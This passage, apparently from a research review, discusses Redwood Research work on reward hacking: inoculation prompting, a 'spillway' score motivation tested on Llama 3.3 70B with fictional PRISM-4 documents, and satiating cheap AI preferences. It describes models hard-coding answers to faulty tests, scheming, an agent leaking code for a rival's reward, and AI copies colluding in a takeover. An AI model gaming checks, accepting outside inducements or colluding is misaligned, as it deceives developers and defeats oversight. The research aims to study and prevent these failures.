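- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the training instruction, or something close to it, can bring the bad behaviour back.
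- *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* used a set of realistic reward hacks. The only prompt that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt that had generated the hacks in the first place.

One possible reason is that if the instruction is always to cheat, the model has no need to read it. The model can earn the same reward by cheating indiscriminately, and may keep cheating after the instruction is removed. Redwood Research suggests mixing in some training without the instruction, on tasks where the developers trust the scoring. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explores a related idea, in which a label describes how somebody will evaluate the model's work. Because the label varies, the model has to pay attention to it. Developers could later give the model a label describing a far more careful evaluation than they could carry out in practice.

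Inoculation prompting may also make things worse on the other two rankings. A model that cheats on nearly every training task gets a lot of practice at finding weaknesses in its graders, which should make it better at influencing them later. Redwood Research also worries that the method could make scheming more likely. Developers ask for the cheating so that the model's willingness to follow instructions survives training. A model that often thinks about this may more easily discover scheming, where it performs well in training so that its own goal survives. This is speculative, but if it is right, a measure against goals close to reward could encourage goals far downstream of reward.

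### A spillway for reward hacking

Flawed reward may put some pressure on a model to cheat, whatever its developers do. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes choosing in advance which motive will absorb that pressure, much as a dam's spillway carries excess water away through a safe channel.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers teach the model that it wants a high score on its current task. If the model later cheats, the weight update should strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous motive, such as a desire for power. In deployment, the developers tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose a coding problem has a faulty test. In training, an honest solution might have scored 0 and a hard-coded solution 1. In deployment, both score 1, so the desire for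 a high score gives the model no reason to cheat, and its other motives can determine which solution it writes.

The design accepts a goal close to reinforcement and tries to make it safe on manipulability and episode-boundedness. The score is what the developers' scoring function would give the work, not a stored number, so overwriting a record of the score would not change it. Redwood Research compares this to a student who takes pride in work that deserves a good grade, even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. The desire covers only the current task and is capped, so a score of 1.5 would be no better than 1.

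*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a spillway motivation, and then on 200 problems where PRISM-4 had no guaranteed score and decided to cheat. Reinforcement learning followed, on 93 programming problems that each had one faulty test, so a correct solution earned nothing. The model could see the tests and hard-code the answers. Finally, the researchers told it that its score was guaranteed and gave it new problems. They compared this with several inoculation prompts:

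| Method | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and worked examples | about 10% |
| Spillway documents alone | about 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | about 50% |
| Instruction naming the exact trick | about 0% |

The researchers call the comparison with inoculation prompting unfair because the models in those runs had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The worked examples also used the trick that training later rewarded. Developers who knew about a trick in advance could often penalise it directly, which limits the usefulness of both the worked examples and the most successful prompt in the table.

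It isn't clear that the model learned the intended motive. When its score wasn't guaranteed, it cheated even on simple tasks with correct tests, where honest work would have earned full marks. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post suggested that the model may just have learned to cheat under one prompt and not under another. They proposed changing only a few words of the training prompt to see whether the meaning mattered. It is also discouraging that the documents alone failed, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that such documents don't stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misalignment.

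Even if a spillway works, talking about scores might make the model cheat earlier and more often in training. The model might also come to associate its new skills with earning a score, and use them less once the score is guaranteed. Redwood Research adds that a model with one coherent desire for a score may be better at planning, and so at scheming, than one with a collection of cheating habits.

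### Cheap for developers and cheap for others

The spillway is a special case of a broader proposal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers should often give a model what it wants when this costs them little, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Suppose a model wants training to reinforce its actions but doesn't care whether anyone uses the resulting weights. The developers could compute the update and discard the result, which would add about 70% to the cost of running the model. A model that already has most of what it wants gains less by seizing control and has less reason to conceal its preferences.

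The effect of guaranteeing reward depends on the model's other goals. If the model mostly seeks reward but also has the goal of being helpful, the guarantee should leave helpfulness as its main motive. If its remaining motive is long-term power, the guarantee could leave it acting much like a schemer, although it would still have a reason to avoid getting caught. Satisfying a goal near reinforcement can therefore give more influence to one far downstream. A satisfied model might also try less hard.

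Another problem is that outsiders can also sway the agent with a small reward. Suppose a rival offers the shop's agent a reward of 1 for leaking the shop's code, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance the rival will deliver it. The leak has an expected reward of 0.7, while honest work earns 0.6 on average, so an agent that cares only about reward leaks the code. If the developers guarantee a reward of 1 for cooperating, and the agent is 95% sure they will deliver it, honesty has an expected reward of 0.95 and the agent turns down the rival's offer.

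If the agent always wanted more reward, the rival could promise 100, which would be worth 2 to the agent even at a 2% chance of payment. Because its desire has a ceiling of 1, the rival has to be more believable than the developers. That may not be difficult if the developers have lied to the model before or look likely to lose control of it.

The outsider could be another AI. Redwood Research imagines one ambitious copy of a model promising reward to the others if they help it take over. The promise would be believable if the takeover looked likely to succeed, because delivering the reward afterwards would use almost none of the copy's resources.

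Redwood Research therefore wants a spillway motivation to respond only to scores that the developers approve. One way to train this would be to put copies of the model in identical-looking situations, reward each copy according to a different person's reward function, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own. When that copy couldn't tell whose reward function applied, it would have learned to assume it was the developers'. It is an open question whether the model would keep assuming this when faced with a clever and well-informed outsider.

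### Would a bounded goal stay bounded?

The main argument for preferring a bounded reward-seeker is that a schemer is harder to satisfy and harder to notice. If training is likely to produce one or the other, developers have more time and more room to make deals with the reward-seeker.

The opposing argument is that the model's goal won't stay bounded once the model thinks about it. The goal of "a high score on this task" makes sense in training but gives little guidance to an AI that can affect almost anything. Redwood Research asks what such an AI would think about having full control over its own reward, or about the stars.

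Redwood Research accepts much of both arguments, and the disagreement is partly about timing. A bounded goal has little opportunity to change in an agent that spends an hour on a checkout and keeps no memory of it. If an agent works for a year and shares notes with thousands of copies, a guarantee based on what it wanted on the first day is much weaker. Redwood Research doesn't expect reward-seekers, even satisfied ones, to stay safe once they are far more capable than humans. It would put roughly 30% of effort into preventing such goals from arising or taking hold, and roughly 10% into making them safer if they do.
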